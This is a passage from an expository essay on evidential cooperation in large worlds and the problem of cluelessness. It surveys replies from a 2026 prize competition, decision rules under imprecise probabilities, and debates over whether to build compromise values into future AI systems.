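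He replaces the single probability for each claim with a set of probability functions, each a reasonable way of filling in what we don't know. One act is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under all of them. In the two-world example, switching gains the suffering reducer 100 × (p − q) − 1 units. If her influence, p − q, could reasonably be anything from 0.01 to 5 percentage points, the result ranges from −0.99 to 4, so neither switching nor refusing to switch is better. Unknown agents make the range so much wider that it would still include both gains and losses if she were offered one more unit for switching.

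DiGiovanni argues that we are not entitled to assume that the effects we are unaware of cancel out exactly. If we were, it would be odd that discovering a new consideration often changes our view of the others. He adds that altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their conclusions. ECL may be an example. An altruist who tried to list every consequence of her acts in 2010 would probably have left out what they implied about distant civilisations, so anyone impressed by the argument for ECL has reason to suspect that more such considerations remain undiscovered.

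Gregory Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, prefers to keep a single probability but recognise that it is fragile, meaning that further investigation could change it a great deal. He considers many questions about the deep future extremely hard but not wholly intractable, and thinks it a grave mistake to guess at them while putting great effort into easier, less important ones. This approach is attractive where investigation can make progress, but it helps the suffering reducer less because she gets no feedback from distant regions.

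*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, a forum post from August 2026, compares such worries to radical scepticism. If we had to give up every belief we could not prove to a determined sceptic, we would have almost none left. The comparison helps someone who is already confident that saving a child is good and sees no reason to let a philosophical argument shake her. It does less to defend ECL, because hardly anyone was confident that we should help distant art lovers before hearing a philosophical argument for doing so.

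### Answers from the 2026 competition

In August 2026 an online forum for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with limited resources, held a competition for replies to DiGiovanni. It received 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). The judges awarded the ordinary prizes but withheld a prize of up to $50,000 for a decisive critique or an original solution, and the winning essays did not significantly change their minds. The judges knew the subject but were not detached from the debate, since DiGiovanni was one of the three and the other two had also written about cluelessness.

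Elliott Thornley's winning argument was about randomising. Suppose you have no idea whether some claim is true, so that any probability from below 1 per cent to above 99 per cent is reasonable. You can save 100 people if it is true, save 100 people if it is false, or save one person for certain. Neither gamble beats the certain rescue under every probability. But if you toss a fair coin to decide which gamble to take, you save 50 people on average whatever the probability is. You can therefore justifiably prefer the coin toss to the certain rescue, which means you can still rank at least one pair of options.

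Thornley generalises this into a rule that people should avoid any act that is best under none of the reasonable probability functions, and choose an act that is uniquely best under at least one. For the suffering reducer, switching is best if her influence is five points and staying is best if it is a hundredth of a point, so the rule permits both. Jesse Clifton, another of the judges, called this a very thin form of support, since an act can be best under one function and terrible under another.

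Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, objects to requiring unanimity at all. If one function out of thousands gives a different answer from the rest, DiGiovanni's rule goes from a clear preference to no verdict. Vinding suggests that preferences can come in degrees. One way to measure them is to divide the difference between the midpoints of the two acts' ranges of expected values by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. If staying counts as exactly zero, switching has a midpoint of about 1.5 and a half-width of about 2.5, which gives a score of 0.6 in its favour. But if her influence could be at most 1.5 points instead of five, the midpoint drops to about −0.25 and she should stay. The right answer therefore depends on where the range ends, and DiGiovanni thinks we can't say where that is.

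Clifton also pointed out that adding the same background to both acts can reverse the ranking. Vinding gives an example with four probability functions, applied here to the suffering reducer's two options. The background is worth −1 under the first two functions and 1 under the other two.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
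| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Switch, with background | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Stay, with background | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Vinding replies that this result may be reasonable, because the background changes what we expect the total outcome to be. But the result is hard to accept for decisions about a multiverse, because the background would include everything that happens in regions about which the decision-maker's choice gives no evidence. Her decision could then depend on what happens there.

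Another approach is to set aside the effects one is clueless about and decide based on the rest. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin and colleagues, 2025) develops two versions of this idea and argues that it favours helping people in the near term over trying to shape the distant future. The bottom-up version sets aside each individual for whom it is unclear which act is better, then adds up the effects on everyone else. Its drawback is that it can reject an act whose total outcome is better whatever the facts turn out to be. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (2026) defends this version on the grounds that altruism is ultimately about particular people.

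Bracketing would probably lead the suffering reducer back to relief work, because she can identify people nearby whom it helps. For any given sufferer in a distant region, she would have to be confident that her switching makes help more likely, after allowing for every unknown agent who might affect that person. Bracketing is the most useful method for someone who fears she is clueless, but it tends to exclude the agents on whom ECL depends.

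### Carlsmith's caution

Even someone who rejects all these arguments may doubt that anyone should act on ECL yet. Carlsmith, in a 2021 passage quoted by Jim Buhler, strongly suspects that trying to do so with our present understanding "will end up looking very misguided in hindsight", even if the decision theory behind it is correct. He borrows Nick Bostrom's image of a ladder of deliberation, where each further step of reasoning may reverse the conclusion, and thinks we are on an early rung. Oesterheld's colleague Lukas Gloor has also said it is legitimate to question whether humans can get the details right enough to gain anything from trade.

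Oesterheld gives an example of how a conclusion might reverse. Peace between nuclear powers seems good by almost anyone's values. But humanity might survive a nuclear war, and the survivors might care less about violence. If enough distant cooperators wanted societies to live by such values, ECL would favour sabotaging peace. Oesterheld does not find this plausible, because it rests on too many doubtful assumptions. He also expects survivors to become more tribal, which would give their values less weight in a compromise. His objections are sensible, but each adds another step to the chain of reasoning.

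Carlsmith has a suspicion about where the reasoning will lead but does not identify a specific mistake in it. The suspicion is still a good reason to prefer measures that would do little harm if the reasoning were wrong.

### What supporters recommend

The recommendations differ greatly in what they would cost if ECL were false.

| Recommendation | Supporter | Loss if ECL is false |
|---|---|---|
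| Promote ordinary cooperation between people with different goals | Oesterheld | Little, since it is usually worthwhile anyway |
| Help future AI systems reason well about decision theory | Oesterheld, Finnveden | Some effort, much of it useful for other reasons |
| Study ECL and persuade others of it | Oesterheld | The time and money spent |
| Promote a mixture of values instead of one's own | Oesterheld | Influence that could have served one's own values |
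| Give other people's values at least a tenth of the weight of one's own | Finnveden | One's own goals, whenever others stand to gain over ten times as much |
| Build the compromise values into a powerful AI | Oesterheld, as an idea to explore | Much of what one's own values could have achieved, perhaps permanently |

Oesterheld gives an example of ordinary cooperation in which two groups on Earth face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Suppose both groups' values are equally common in the multiverse. A third party who accepts ECL should then care about the total, which is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does. Each group that cooperates adds 1 to the total, so she should encourage both to cooperate even if she shares neither group's goals.

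If one of the groups accepts ECL, it should care about the same totals and cooperate in a single round. In repeated dealings it should not cooperate unconditionally, because the other group would then do best by always defecting. It may need to punish defection, as in ordinary game theory. Most people already have reason to keep the peace and honour agreements, so ECL rarely changes what they should do.

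Changing which values one promotes requires a greater sacrifice. Oesterheld describes groups across the multiverse pulling on a rope, some towards more concern for suffering and others towards more concern for nature or happiness. If a suffering reducer pulls harder, that is evidence that her opponents elsewhere do the same. He suggests promoting moral pluralism, encouraging people to reflect on their values and favouring concerns that many agents share. He describes himself as primarily a utilitarian, so if ECL fails, persuading other utilitarians to care about things besides welfare works against his own values.

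He is more hesitant about reflection. People often support moral debate because they expect their own side to win, and they can't all be right. Debate can also drive opinions further apart.

Finnveden's list of possible implications is more specific, though he warns that any particular item may be wrong. Some people mainly want the future to contain a great deal of good, while others mainly want it to avoid terrible suffering. Finnveden thinks each group should give the other's values at least 10 per cent of the weight it gives its own. Someone in the second group would then give up one unit of suffering reduction whenever doing so produced more than ten units of what the first group values.

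If ten times as many distant agents share a person's view of suffering as share their view of a good future, but correlate with that person only half as strongly, work against suffering becomes 10 × ½ = 5 times as valuable. Finnveden also thinks preventing human extinction from causes other than AI could matter slightly less, because alien civilisations might use some of the space we would leave empty, though the reduction is unlikely to be as much as half. These multipliers are all rough guesses about the quantities that an argument from cluelessness calls into question.

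### Leaving the decision to better reasoners

Oesterheld and Finnveden both expect future decision-makers to understand distant agents better than we do, and they focus especially on how AI systems will reason. Oesterheld considers giving an AI the compromise goals directly, for instance by telling it to identify the universe's cooperators and combine their values. He warns that if ECL does not work, making an AI care about alien values would be much worse than giving it ours.

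Some invented figures illustrate how uneven the risk is. Suppose an AI with human values achieves 100 units by human standards. An AI with compromise values achieves 150 if ECL works, counting the help we can expect from elsewhere, but only 20 if it doesn't. If π is the probability that ECL works, building in the compromise is worthwhile only if 150π + 20(1 − π) exceeds 100, which requires π to be above about 62 per cent. An AI that starts with human values and correctly works out whether to cooperate gets 150 if ECL works and 100 if it doesn't, so it does at least as well as the compromise AI in both cases.

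Oesterheld prefers this last approach. Such an AI could correct our mistakes about the terms of a compromise, and could stop cooperating if it discovered that nobody else existed. Its original values would still matter. If m equally powerful civilisations each contribute a share of 1/m to the goals of m AIs, each civilisation's total influence is m × 1/m = 1, the same as if it had shaped only its own AI.

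Nguyen has argued that the matter may be urgent, because in some situations we might be able to make future AI systems more likely to practise ECL only if we act now. Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, asked what anyone could usefully do about it. The obvious method is to give AI systems a decision theory that recommends ECL, but Dai doubts that humans will solve the open problems in decision theory in time to trust such a theory with such important choices. He thinks it wiser to make sure that AI is philosophically competent and let it settle decision theory before it acts. Nguyen agreed with much of this, and said that a lack of exciting ideas was one reason for not working on the problem full time.

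Dai's proposal is appealing because it would be worth following whether or not ECL is true. But it assumes that people can make AI philosophically competent and that nothing irreversible happens first. Finnveden points out that waiting could go wrong if a successor that follows EDT learns too much too early and loses its acausal influence, as the players did when they heard the postal worker's forecast. AI systems might also make rash commitments because they believe others are racing to commit first. Finnveden suggests it might be better to keep early systems from thinking about these subjects until they and we are more competent.

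### Where research stands

Few people now appear to be working on ECL itself. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of the subject lists nine pieces from 2023 but states that ECL "is not currently one of our research priorities". Buhler already thought in 2023 that neither studying nor promoting ECL was a priority. He has since become more doubtful about other speculative ways of doing good, because they also seem to him to rest on arbitrary best guesses.

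Aldred's emphasis has also changed. In their earlier text, Aldred and Nguyen treated cluelessness as no special threat to ECL. In August 2026 Aldred called DiGiovanni's argument the most crucial consideration for effective altruists since longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. The $50,000 prize remains open, and its funder, Macroscopic Ventures, may pay strong contestants to keep working on cluelessness.
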